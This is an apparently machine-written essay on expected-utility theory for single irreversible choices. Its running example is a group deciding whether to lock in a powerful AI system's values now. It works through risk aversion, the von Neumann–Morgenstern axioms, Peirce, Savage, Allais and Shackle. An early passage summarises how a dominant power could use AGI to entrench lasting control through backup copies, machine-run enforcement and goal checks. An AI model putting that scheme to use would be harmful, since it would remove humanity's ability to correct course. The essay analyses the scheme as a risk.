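# Expected-utility maximization for single irreversible choices that shape humanity's future

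## The choice in question and the terms needed to discuss it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when the results of an act are uncertain. A chooser calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its utility, a number for how desirable it is, and adding up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the theory as the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility. The older of the two main defences of this rule is that people who follow it do well over a long series of choices. The newer one derives the rule from axioms about which preferences are consistent.

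Some decisions can be made only once and cannot be reversed, such as when a company or state fixes the values of a very powerful AI system or launches a technology that might end humanity. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the expected-utility rule should govern such choices, and about how cautious someone who follows the rule should be.

### One choice about the whole future

Suppose that a group controls the most capable AI system in the world and can permanently fix the system's values now. The group estimates a 0.85 probability that it has the values right, in which case humanity gets a future worth 100. With probability 0.15 the group is mistaken, and humanity is permanently left with a future worth 0. The group could instead take a slower path, with more testing and more argument about which values to fix. This would delay or give up some benefits, but it leads to a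 future worth 80 for certain. A real delay would carry its own dangers, but treating the outcome as certain keeps the arithmetic simple.

*Lock-in* means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a dominant power might use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to achieve lock-in. AGI is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The power would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put that AGI in charge of the country, or build police and military machines that obey the same constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed. As later systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that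 they still had the original goals.

The definition uses the word "cannot", but rulers who could change a society's values and never do leave much the same future as rulers who have lost the power to change them. Forethought therefore favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on uncertainty. Under this definition, a feature of society locks in at the moment after which far fewer long-run possibilities have any real probability. The example works with either kind of permanence.

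The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Locking in now has an expected value of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85, compared with 80 for the slow path. A *risk-neutral* group, one that ranks options by expected value alone, therefore locks in. It would do so at any probability of success above 0.80.

Ordinarily, there is some reassurance in following an expected-value calculation. If the group could take the same gamble on 1,000 independent worlds, about 850 would go well. The average value would very probably fall between 81 and 89, above the 80 that caution would secure on every world. This follows from the laws of large numbers, theorems showing that the average gain over many independent trials of one gamble is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the gamble's expected value. This is the *long-run justification*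 of expected value. With a single world, there is nothing to average, and the gamble will make the future worth either 100 or 0, not 85.

In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian illustrate the difficulty with a more lopsided gamble. A donor can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 10 lives in expectation, but a donor who chooses only once has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian think the donor should gamble anyway, but they accept that average results over many choices can't be the reason, and that maximizing expected utility needs some other justification. Unlike their gamble, the lock-in gamble will probably succeed. The worry is its 15% chance of failure, because no later win could make up for the loss.

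### What the numbers stand for

There is no record of earlier lock-ins from which to calculate a frequency, so the 0.85 has to be a *degree of belief*, a measure of how confident the group is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, which uses bets. A person's degree of belief in an event is 0.85 if that person would buy or sell, for 0.85 units of utility, a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Utility measures how much the person wants something. Because bets on the fate of the world can be hard to collect, the usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. The definition also applies to events that can happen only once. Whether the group has good grounds for 0.85, rather than 0.7 or 0.95, is a separate question, and in practice probably a harder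 one.

The values 0, 80 and 100 measure how good the whole future is. They could, for example, count good lives, in which case the slow path contains four-fifths as many as a successful lock-in. The 0 could stand for extinction, or for a civilisation that survives for a billion years under worthless values. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events other than extinction can also have effects on astronomical timescales, and that values, institutions and the distribution of power might all lock in during the coming century.

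An *absorbing state* is a condition that, once entered, is never left. *Absorbing barrier*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a poker player who has gone broke and is out of the game. For humanity, it lists extinction and a dystopian lock-in. The entry uses "ruin" as another name for an absorbing state, but a permanent condition can also be good, so it is more useful to reserve *ruin* for entry into a very bad one. In the example, locking in leads to an absorbing state whether the gamble turns out well or badly, but only the bad outcome is ruin.

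### Expected utility and the square root

The sums so far have used the outcomes' values directly. A *utility function*, u, converts each value into another number, its utility. *Expected utility* is the same sum with utilities in place of values. If an option's outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility is p₁u(v₁) + p₂u(v₂) + …

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, work through the simplest case, a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Accepting the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, compared with $0 for declining, so the bettor should accept. They assume that the bettor values each dollar the same whether richer or poorer. Utility is then a linear function of money, so expected utility and expected value rank options the same way. If the assumption fails, the two rankings can differ.

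They disagree in the lock-in example if the group's utility is the square root of value. A value of 100 then has a utility of 10, a value of 80 has a utility of about 8.94, and a value of 0 has a utility of 0.

| | Lock in now | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 100 with probability 0.85, 0 with probability 0.15 | 80 for certain |
| Expected value | 85 | 80 |
| Expected utility (square root) | 8.5 | 8.94 |

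The group now takes the slow path, and it is still maximizing expected utility. Its choice shows *risk aversion*, a preference for a safer option over a riskier one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. The gamble's expected utility of 8.5 equals the utility of a certain future worth 72.25, so the group would prefer any sure path worth more than that. It would lock in only if the probability of success rose above about 0.894. It therefore tolerates a little under an 11% chance of losing everything, compared with up to 20% for the risk-neutral group.

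Anthropic already includes some kind of risk aversion in its guidance for its AI model Claude. It asks Claude to prefer cautious actions, all else being equal, and to accept "a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance", especially in novel or unclear situations.

Even if everyone agrees that 100 is better than 80 and 80 is better than 0, the shape of the curve matters, because the order of the outcomes does not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If walking dry and unburdened has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice depends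 on the relative spacing between utilities, while their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The lock-in choice therefore depends on one number, the utility of a future worth 80. If the permanent loss has utility 0 and the best future has utility 1, the group should take the slow path when that number is above 0.85 and lock in when it is below. A straight-line utility function gives 0.80, which favors locking in, while the square root gives 0.894, which favors the slow path. Among curves that raise value to a fixed power, the better option changes at a power of about 0.73, so a fairly gentle bend from the straight line (a power of 1) toward the square root (a power of 0.5) is enough to favor the slow path.

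The result also depends on how complete the loss would be. If the bad outcome were worth more than about 8.8 instead of 0, the square-root group would go back to locking in. Even extinction might not be a complete loss. Forethought estimates a more than 50% chance that, if humans died out while most other mammals survived, some other species would eventually rebuild civilisation. A reader who accepts that estimate and thinks such a civilisation would be worth something should not assign extinction a value of 0.

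### Two questions

A group might take the slow path for either of two reasons, and the choice alone does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second cup would add nothing. The second drinker enjoys each cup equally but wants a guaranteed minimum, and would give it up only for a very good upside.

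When the choice concerns humanity's future, the first kind of chooser thinks each point between 80 and 100 matters less than each point below 80. A utility function can represent this view. The second kind values every point equally but still refuses to risk the first 80 for a chance at 20 more, even when the gamble has the higher expected value. If the second chooser has described their values accurately, they are not maximizing the expected value of the outcomes to them.

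The second chooser denies that a single choice must follow the expected-utility rule. Those who think it must rely mainly on the independence axiom, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two the chooser prefers. One alternative to the rule is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a chooser give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes.

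Someone who accepts the rule must still decide how curved utility should be over the value of the entire future. Utility curves over money because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Here the quantity is already goodness, so it is less obvious why an extra unit should count for less. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian hold that saving ten lives is ten times as important as saving one, other things equal, which makes utility a straight line if value is a count of lives. The philosopher John Broome treats utility as a measure of how good outcomes objectively are. If 0, 80 and 100 are already that measure, utility cannot curve over them. Many decision theorists instead treat utility as a measure of preference, including preference among gambles, so the curve may simply reflect the chooser's attitude to risk.

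People often argue about one of these questions using arguments that bear on the other. Critics who complain that expected utility theory would have humanity bet everything on an 85% chance are objecting to a linear utility function. Similarly, deriving the rule from axioms doesn't show that the group should lock in, because the same axioms allow a square-root utility function.

### Unrepeated, irreversible, shared

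The lock-in choice is made only once, cannot be reversed, and has an outcome that everyone shares. Each of these properties can occur without the others, and each causes different problems.

Hájek and Jackson's coin toss, offered once, is only unrepeated, since the loser is out a dollar and carries on. People choose a career, spouse or home only a few times in a life, with different possible outcomes each time, but they do change jobs and move house. An unrepeated choice has no average over trials, and so no long-run justification. Even then, a small one-off gamble is usually one of many different gambles whose wins and losses partly offset each other, whereas a gamble with the whole future is too large for anything else to offset.

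Irreversibility is a different problem, and repetition can make it worse. If the group had to face the lock-in gamble ten times, with any loss permanent, its probability of avoiding a loss every time would be only about 0.2. Anthropic's guidance to Claude treats the two concerns separately, with one instruction about variance and another about giving proper weight to unrecoverable situations. *Metis AI* (2026) distinguishes them less sharply. It criticizes expected-value optimization for treating an irreversible decision as a one-shot calculation, and so underweighting the value of keeping options open while new information arrives. Open options do have value, but a chooser can include it in the expected-value calculation by listing what each path would allow later. In the example, the slow path's 80 already includes whatever the group would gain by learning more before it commits.

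Two cases isolate the third feature. In the first, 1,000 people each run a separate 15% risk of death, and close to 150 of them will die. In the second, a single draw decides for everyone, with a 15% chance that all 1,000 die. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 150 and each person faces the same unrepeated, irreversible risk, but the results average out across people only in the first. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian use this point to argue against the idea that a community of like-minded choosers can stand in for a long run. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and the whole community works on deflecting it, there is still a 95% chance that their work makes no difference.

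A shared outcome also raises a question of authority that a private gamble does not. Someone who takes a 15% risk with only their own life can decide based on their own attitude to risk alone. The group in the example sets the risk for everyone alive and everyone who might live later, many of whom might have preferred the 80.

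## 1738 to 1954: from long-run averages to axioms about single choices

The long-run justification depends on how quickly the average result approaches the expected value as gambles are repeated. Suppose a gamble has an expected value of μ and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far results tend to fall from μ. Over n independent gambles of the same kind, the average result has a standard deviation of σ/√n. This is because wins and losses partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of only σ√n, and the average is that total divided by n.

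For the lock-in gamble, which yields 100 with probability 0.85 and otherwise 0, the mean μ is 85 and the standard deviation σ is about 35.7. The average over 100 independent worlds has a standard deviation of about 3.6. Averaging over 10,000 worlds, a hundred times as many, reduces it to a tenth of that, about 0.36.

Chebyshev's inequality, a nineteenth-century result, caps the probability that the average differs from μ by d or more at σ²/(nd²). For any fixed d, this bound falls toward 0 as n grows, so the probability does too, which is the *weak law of large numbers*. In the example, the probability that the average differs from 85 by 5 or more is at most 51/n, or about 5% for 1,000 worlds. For one world the bound is 51, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

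The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972), adds that the long-run argument assumes the gambler considers each bet's wins and losses small. He also points out that early writers on probability instead defended the expected-value rule as fair between players. Even Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi*, which contains the first mathematical step toward the weak law of large numbers, seems to give only the fairness argument.

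### Bernoulli's logarithm

Jacob's nephew Daniel Bernoulli broke with the rule in 1738. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, which appeared in English in 1954, Bernoulli noted that mathematicians all agreed on the rule but described sensible people who ignore it. A poor person who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats might well sell it for 9,000, although its expected value is 10,000. A prudent merchant insures a ship even though the merchant knows that the insurer profits on average.

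The most famous case is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The first head lands on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and wins the player 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Under the expected-value rule, a player should pay any entry fee. But Savage calculates that someone who pays $128 has only a 1 in 64 chance of at least breaking even, and otherwise loses $64 or more.

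Bernoulli's answer was that an extra ducat is worth less to a person who already has many. If its worth is inversely proportional to the person's wealth, utility is the logarithm of wealth. The sum then converges, and for a player with no other money the St Petersburg game is worth exactly $4. (The logarithm later gained a separate defence, as a rule for making reinvested wealth grow.)

Savage thought logarithmic utility was reasonable for moderate sums but absurd for extreme ones. A person with $1 million who followed it would be indifferent between keeping that fortune and a coin toss that would leave them with either $10,000 or $100 million. Larger prizes can also make the St Petersburg game infinitely attractive again. Savage therefore agreed with Gabriel Cramer, who had anticipated most of Bernoulli's ideas in a letter, that the utility of money must have an upper limit. It probably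 has a lower limit too, since people accept slight risks of losing everything they own to avoid more moderate losses. The lower limit matters in the lock-in example because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A group with logarithmic utility over the value of the future would refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of a worthless future, no matter how much it could gain.

Bernoulli averaged utility instead of money but gave no new reason for averaging. If a person plays the St Petersburg game once, the average utility over many plays is as hypothetical as the average payout. Savage reports that economists were still raising this objection two centuries later, asking why the range or variance of possible utilities shouldn't count alongside the mean.

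### Peirce's two packs of cards

In *The Doctrine of Chances*, an article in the *Popular Science Monthly* of March 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a similar gap in the idea of probability itself. Morris Cohen reprinted the article in the collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923).

Peirce imagined a person who must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other holds 25 black and 1 red. A red card brings eternal happiness, a black card brings eternal misery, and the person can never repeat the draw. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the person ought to choose the mostly red pack.

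Peirce could not explain why, however, because he took a probability to be a proportion in a long series, a view he credited to the English logician John Venn. On this view, an inference is 96% probable if inferences of that kind, continued long enough, turn out true about 96% of the time. In a single case the conclusion is either true or false, and the proportion does not describe it. A person who chose the red pack and drew the black card would find no consolation in having acted in accordance with reason, and one who drew a red card could regard it only as a happy accident. Nor could the person say that the other pack might have brought misery, since Peirce held that such a conditional is true only if a series of similar cases makes it true.

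Peirce's puzzle has only two outcomes, and everyone agrees which is better, so no utility function or degree of risk aversion could make the black pack the right choice. This separates the question of why probabilities should guide a single choice at all from disagreements about risk aversion.

Peirce argued that treating the draw as one of all the risks a person takes in life does not solve the problem. That series is also finite, so its result may also stray from the probabilities, and it differs from a single draw only in degree. Living forever would not help either, he said, because a gambler who plays long enough eventually meets a run of losses that exhausts any fortune. Doubling the stake after each loss only hides this, because a player who has lost $1, $2 and $4 needs $8 to continue, and sooner or later the money runs out. Peirce said the same of insurance companies and civilisations.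 That is too strong, since an insurer that charges more than its expected claims and lets its reserves grow can have a real chance of never failing. But Peirce was right that a long series does not protect someone if a bad run can force them out of it.

Peirce's solution was to enlarge the reasoner's interests. He argued that people can reason logically about chances only if they care about what happens in all cases of the same sort, whoever faces them. Their concern must extend to an unlimited community that includes any beings with whom they could have intellectual contact and reaches beyond the present geological epoch. "Logic is rooted in the social principle," Peirce wrote. He compared this concern to that of a soldier who runs at a wall knowing that he will probably be shot, but also that the fort will fall if the whole regiment rushes forward. The person with the two packs need not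 be so heroic, and need only recognise that someone who cared equally about every such draw would choose the red pack, and do the same.

### When the community draws the card

If a red card let humanity continue and a black card ended it, the draw would have the same form as the lock-in gamble. Someone who cares about everyone would no longer have a series of draws to average over, because a single draw would decide the outcome for the whole community, as with Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's asteroid.

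Peirce's community could include other intelligent species. If many civilisations each faced the choice, about 25 in 26 of those that chose the red pack would survive, so a reasoner who cared about them all would have a reason to choose it. But that reason depends on such civilisations existing, and it would be strange if discovering that humanity is alone could overturn the case for the red pack.

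Peirce admitted that we can have no reason to think that the human race, or any intellectual race, will exist forever. He asked only for a hope that the community will outlast any date one could name. That hope gives no reason to prefer either pack, since someone who draws from the mostly black one can hope just as sincerely for a red card. And a community that kept drawing, even from the red pack, would eventually be ruined, like Peirce's gambler.

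The solution was to treat probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency, so that even a single draw can have a probability of 25/26. In *Rational Choice* (1991), the economist Robert Sugden credits Frank Ramsey with showing that preferences among gambles can define such probabilities. That does not explain why anyone should multiply these probabilities by utilities and add up the products.

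### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered that question in 1947, in the second edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must rank gambles by expected utility. Textbooks now state these as four conditions. Below, pA + (1 − p)B means a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can themselves be gambles, in which case the probabilities multiply.

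*Completeness* requires that, of any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Sugden doubts that a rational person must meet this requirement. He imagines Jane, who cannot decide between £10 for certain and a 1 in 1,024 chance of £15,000. She still cannot decide when the sure sum is raised to £10.01, though she clearly prefers £10.01 to £10. If her indecision counted as indifference, she would be indifferent between the gamble and each of the two sums while preferring one sum to the other. Sugden finds no false belief or error of logic in Jane. Her desires do not settle the matter, and people comparing possible futures of a whole civilisation are surely more likely to be in her position than people comparing sums of money.

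*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual defence is the money pump, a series of trades that makes someone with cyclical preferences poorer. Sugden's counterexample is regret. If a person's experience of getting A depends partly on what they turned down, they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without being confused.

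*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the probability of getting A. As the dial turns down from 1 to 0, it must pass a setting at which the gamble and B are equally good. If A is infinitely good, the axiom fails, because the gamble is better than B at every setting above 0 and worse at 0.

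Expected-utility theory cannot be used to choose the red pack in Peirce's puzzle if eternal happiness is infinitely good and eternal misery infinitely bad. Each pack's expected utility then adds plus infinity to minus infinity, which has no defined value. The stakes can be very large, but they must be finite for the theory to apply. People who hold that no gain could justify any risk of extinction, however small, also reject continuity. Savage thought that people do not treat their own deaths this way, because they will accept the small risk of crossing a street to greet a friend.

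*Independence* requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0. Suppose a group prefers the slow path over locking in, and then learns of a 90% chance that a rival has already fixed the future. The group's choice matters only if the rival has not, and in that case the group faces its original decision, so the news gives it no reason to change its plan.

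Savage's version is the *sure-thing principle*. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage knew of hardly any other decision principle that people accept so readily.

### How the proof works

The first step is to measure utility. Let the best future in question be worth 100 and the worst 0, and consider a future worth 80. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the group is indifferent between 80 for certain and a gamble that gives 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This p is unique because independence implies that a higher chance of the better outcome is always preferable. The proof takes this p as the utility of 80. The best future has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

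This is the number that decided the lock-in example: 0.80 for the risk-neutral group and about 0.894 for the square-root group.

A more complicated gamble gives a 0.5 chance of 100, a 0.3 chance of 80 and a 0.2 chance of 0. For the square-root group, a sure 80 is exactly as good as a 0.894 chance of 100 with 0 otherwise. By independence, replacing the 80 with this simpler gamble makes the whole no better or worse for the group. The only possible outcomes are then 100 and 0, and the total chance of 100 is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.894, or about 0.768.

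That total is also the original gamble's expected utility, 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.894 + 0.2 × 0. The group can reduce any other gamble over these futures in the same way, and of two reduced gambles it must prefer the one with the higher chance of 100. It therefore ranks these gambles by expected utility. Any other utility function that represents the same ranking through expected utility differs from this one only in its zero point and unit.

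No step of the argument involves a second gamble. The products and the sum come from combining the probabilities within one gamble, so they would be the same if no other gamble ever followed. Savage discusses an objection involving repetition. A person who would rather live on army rations for a year than on caviar will refuse a lottery with a 1/10 chance of a year of nothing but caviar, but might gladly accept a 1/10 chance of caviar at each meal. Savage replied that these two lotteries have different prizes, since the second almost always produces a mixed diet. Repetition can change the prizes, and the utilities should reflect that, but the rule for evaluating the prizes stays the same.

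Independence also gives Peirce a reason to choose the red pack on a single draw. We can number the positions in each pack from 1 to 26 and arrange the cards so that positions 1 to 24 are red in the red pack and black in the other, position 25 is red in both, and position 26 is black in both. The choice of pack makes no difference at the last two positions, and at the other 24 the red pack brings happiness and the other brings misery. A person who thinks every position equally likely should therefore choose the red pack, without appealing to a community or to further draws. This argument relies on degrees of belief, which Peirce would not have accepted as probabilities.

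### Savage's single decision

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from gambles with known probabilities. Savage instead used seven postulates about preferences among acts to derive both a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If a person would rather have a prize depend on event A than on event B, then A is more probable for that person.

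Savage treated a chain of decisions as one decision among complete plans. Someone making an omelet, for instance, chooses between plans such as "break the sixth egg into the bowl, and if it is rotten have toast", rather than breaking the egg first and deciding later what to do if it is rotten. Taken to its limit, this means that a person makes only one decision in a whole life, namely how to live, and all later choices carry out parts of that plan.

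This makes the single choice the basic case, whereas defenders of the long run treat it as an awkward exception. In Savage's scheme, a person chooses a whole life and does so only once, so the results cannot average out over many lives. Expected utility could not apply to that choice if it required repetition. A thousand small bets are parts of one large gamble, and the law of large numbers describes the probable results of that gamble.

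Savage called the idea "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, since no one can plan even a picnic or a game of chess so completely. People have to work with a "small world", a simplified problem in which they can list the relevant states and consequences. Savage could give no general rule for choosing one. *Making decisions in large worlds* takes this to mean that the theory is valid only in small worlds, where people can feasibly look before every leap. A decision that fixes a civilisation's values is very far from a small world, because the "80 for certain" in the lock-in example stands in for a vast number of uncertain histories that no one could write down.

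Simplification can also distort the probabilities. Savage showed that a person's choices in a small world can satisfy every postulate and still imply the wrong probabilities if the prizes are worth more in some states than in others. Suppose the group's bets imply a 0.85 probability that it has the right values, but each prize would be worth twice as much in the good future as in the bad one. The group's degree of belief is then only about 0.74. If the prizes would be worthless after a failure, the bets would imply certainty of success whatever the group believed. Savage thought this problem unlikely in ordinary cases, such as a lottery whose winning numbers do not otherwise affect a person's life. It is hard to avoid with extinction, because nobody would be alive to benefit from winning a bet on it.

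### Allais's lottery tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais soon produced a case in which many people break the independence axiom and see nothing wrong with it. According to Mongin (2018), Allais discovered it in 1952 and published it in 1953. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) gives the original stakes in francs. In the first problem, A pays 100 million for certain. B pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second problem, C pays 100 million with probability 0.11 and D pays 500 million with probability 0.10. Both C and D pay nothing otherwise.

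Many people choose A and D. They will not risk a certain fortune for a larger one, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. B has a higher expected value than A, 139 million against 100 million, but a curved utility function can explain choosing A. No utility function can explain choosing both A and D, because the two choices contradict each other. With sums in millions, choosing A over B means that 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and choosing D over C means that it is smaller.

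Savage showed where the conflict lies by describing each of the four options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes below are in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person chooses. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By independence, the 89 tickets must not affect the choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

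Savage had also chosen A and D at first. After considering the tickets, he concluded that what mattered in both problems was whether he would exchange 100 million for a 10-to-1 chance of 500 million. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He compared his first answer to the mistake of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who adds a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. If the man already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio.

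This became the standard reply to Allais, which treats the usual choices as an understandable error that people should correct once they see the structure. Allais thought the error lay in the axiom. In *A Million for Sure*, Szpiro quotes him as saying that people accept it because "they do not realize all the implications". Allais explained the usual choices by saying that people value security when they are close to certainty. Only A offers complete security, which can't be seen in any single ticket because it depends on all 100 together. Someone who values that security will feel that the table leaves out the reason for choosing A.

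Savage wrote that anyone who still holds the conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. He neither had nor claimed a proof that such a person is mistaken. His reply works for people who, like him, change their minds when they see the table.

The same disagreement arises over the lock-in. Suppose again that the group learns of a 90% chance that a rival has already fixed the future, and that the rival's future is worth 0. The slow path now offers a 10% chance of 80, and locking in offers an 8.5% chance of 100. A group that chose the slow path because it guaranteed a good future has lost that guarantee, and might now prefer to lock in. That switch would violate independence. A group with square-root utility would still prefer the slow path, because the news divides both expected utilities by ten.

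### What the theorem leaves open

A group that accepts all four axioms can still be risk-neutral, cautious or fond of risk. Savage stressed that the theory does not fundamentally depend on Bernoulli's assumption that extra wealth matters less and less. He and Milton Friedman explored utility curves for money that bend upward over some ranges, so that a person would take some gambles that lose money on average. The axioms also allow such curves for the value of the future.

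In Savage's system, the one broad limit the axioms impose is that utility must be bounded. Savage added in the second edition that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had found, to his surprise, that the seven postulates imply this. The limit does not settle the lock-in example, because a utility curve can be straight from 0 to 100 and flatten only at values a million times higher.

Savage hoped to use the postulates to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. Once the group knows its utility for a future worth 80, it can evaluate a plan with dozens of branches that end in 0, 80 or 100. But the lock-in choice is already as simple as a gamble can be. To find the utility of 80, the group has to ask what probability of success would make it indifferent between locking in and taking the slow path, and any answer between 0 and 1 is consistent with the axioms.

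## 1949 to 1982: economists on choices that cannot be repeated or undone

Anyone who satisfies Savage's postulates has a degree of belief in every event, including events that can happen only once. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought this was the wrong way to treat uncertainty, and that probabilities are useless for the decisions that matter most. He set out an alternative in *Expectation in Economics* (1949), five years before Savage's book, and economists argued about the two approaches through the 1950s.

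### Shackle's crucial decisions

Shackle argued that nobody can repeat what he called a *crucial* decision, because "its very performance destroys forever the conditions in which it was undertaken" (quoted in Crocco, 2000, *The Concept of Degrees of Uncertainty in Keynes, Shackle and Davidson*). A company that builds a factory has spent the money, and its rivals change their plans in response, so it can never face the same choice again. In another formulation, Shackle required only that the chooser cannot rule out that the decision will destroy those conditions. Fixing the values of a very powerful AI system would be crucial in either sense.

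A decision can be crucial even if the same options seem to be available again later. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, gives the example of the British government in early 2020, which spent about two weeks modelling the spread of COVID-19 before it imposed a strict quarantine. The government could still order a quarantine afterwards, but infections had been growing exponentially, and it could no longer contain the outbreak with little harm.

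A crucial decision belongs to no class of similar cases from which anyone could calculate a frequency. Shackle went further and held that even a known frequency is irrelevant to someone who faces a single trial. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) discusses Shackle's example of two cricket captains who roll a die. Australia bats first if it shows a one, and England bats first otherwise. None of the six numbers would surprise anyone, so Shackle concluded that the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" is that we do not know.

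Ellsberg replied with the kind of bet that Savage used to define probability. Most people would rather win $10 if England bats first than if Australia does, which on Savage's test means that they think England more likely to bat first. Ellsberg also doubted that an Australian captain who wanted to bat first would be indifferent between needing a one on the die and needing heads on a coin. This is Peirce's puzzle with smaller stakes, and Shackle's position is as hard to believe as the view that it doesn't matter which pack the person in Peirce's puzzle draws from.

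The bet is a good answer to the claim that known frequencies don't matter in a single trial. It is weaker, and Shackle's case is better, when frequencies are unknown and nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

### Surprise in place of probability

The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a person who assigns them has to list every outcome or reserve some probability for a *residual hypothesis*, Shackle's name for everything the list leaves out. Shackle saw no way to decide how much to reserve, and Derbyshire notes that people tend to reserve too little. For example, people may put the chance of being late tomorrow lower than the sum of the chances they would give separately to oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting someone on the way.

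In the lock-in example, the choice could depend on the residual, the outcomes the group has not thought of. Suppose the group moves 0.05 of the 0.85 probability it gave the outcome worth 100 to this residual, with average value x. Locking in then has an expected value of 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05x, or 80 + 0.05x, and the slow path is still worth 80. A risk-neutral group should lock in if x is positive and refuse if x is negative.

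Shackle replaced probability with *potential surprise*, the surprise a person would feel if an outcome occurred while they still saw the world as they do now. It is zero for an outcome that nothing seems to prevent and highest for one that seems impossible. Kwak's *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory* sets out a later mathematical version by the economist Donald Katzner, which uses a scale from 0 to 1. In any complete list of rival outcomes, at least one must have zero surprise, but any number of them can. If snow tomorrow has a potential surprise of 0.6 and rain 0.2, then "snow or rain" has 0.2, the lower of the two. Because the figures need not add up to a fixed total, a person who thinks of a new possibility can rate it without revising the others.

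In Shackle's theory, a person judges an option by two of its outcomes instead of adding up all of them. These are the *focus-gain* and the *focus-loss*, the good and bad outcomes that most hold the person's attention. Larger gains and losses attract more attention, and more surprising ones attract less. An investor might think mainly about a large profit that would be mildly surprising, and ignore both an enormous profit that would be astonishing and a small one that seems perfectly possible. The investor then compares investments only by their focus-gains and focus-losses.

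Shackle's rule is poor advice, though it may well describe how many people think about large, unique choices. If neither success nor failure would surprise the group, locking in has a focus-gain of 100 and a focus-loss of 0, whether the probability of success is 0.85 or 0.5. Because Shackle thought that a 1 in 6 chance involves no surprise, his rule also gives no reason to prefer a pack of five red cards and one black to a pack of five black and one red.

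Crocco also finds a contradiction in Shackle's theory. Shackle counted only certainty as knowledge, which implies that people facing crucial decisions know nothing about the results. But people who knew nothing would have no basis for finding one outcome more surprising than another. Shackle wrote in 1959 that a person who thought any act could have any result would find every act equally wise. Crocco concludes that people facing crucial decisions have partial knowledge, and that their uncertainty comes in degrees.

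### Why most economists sided with Savage

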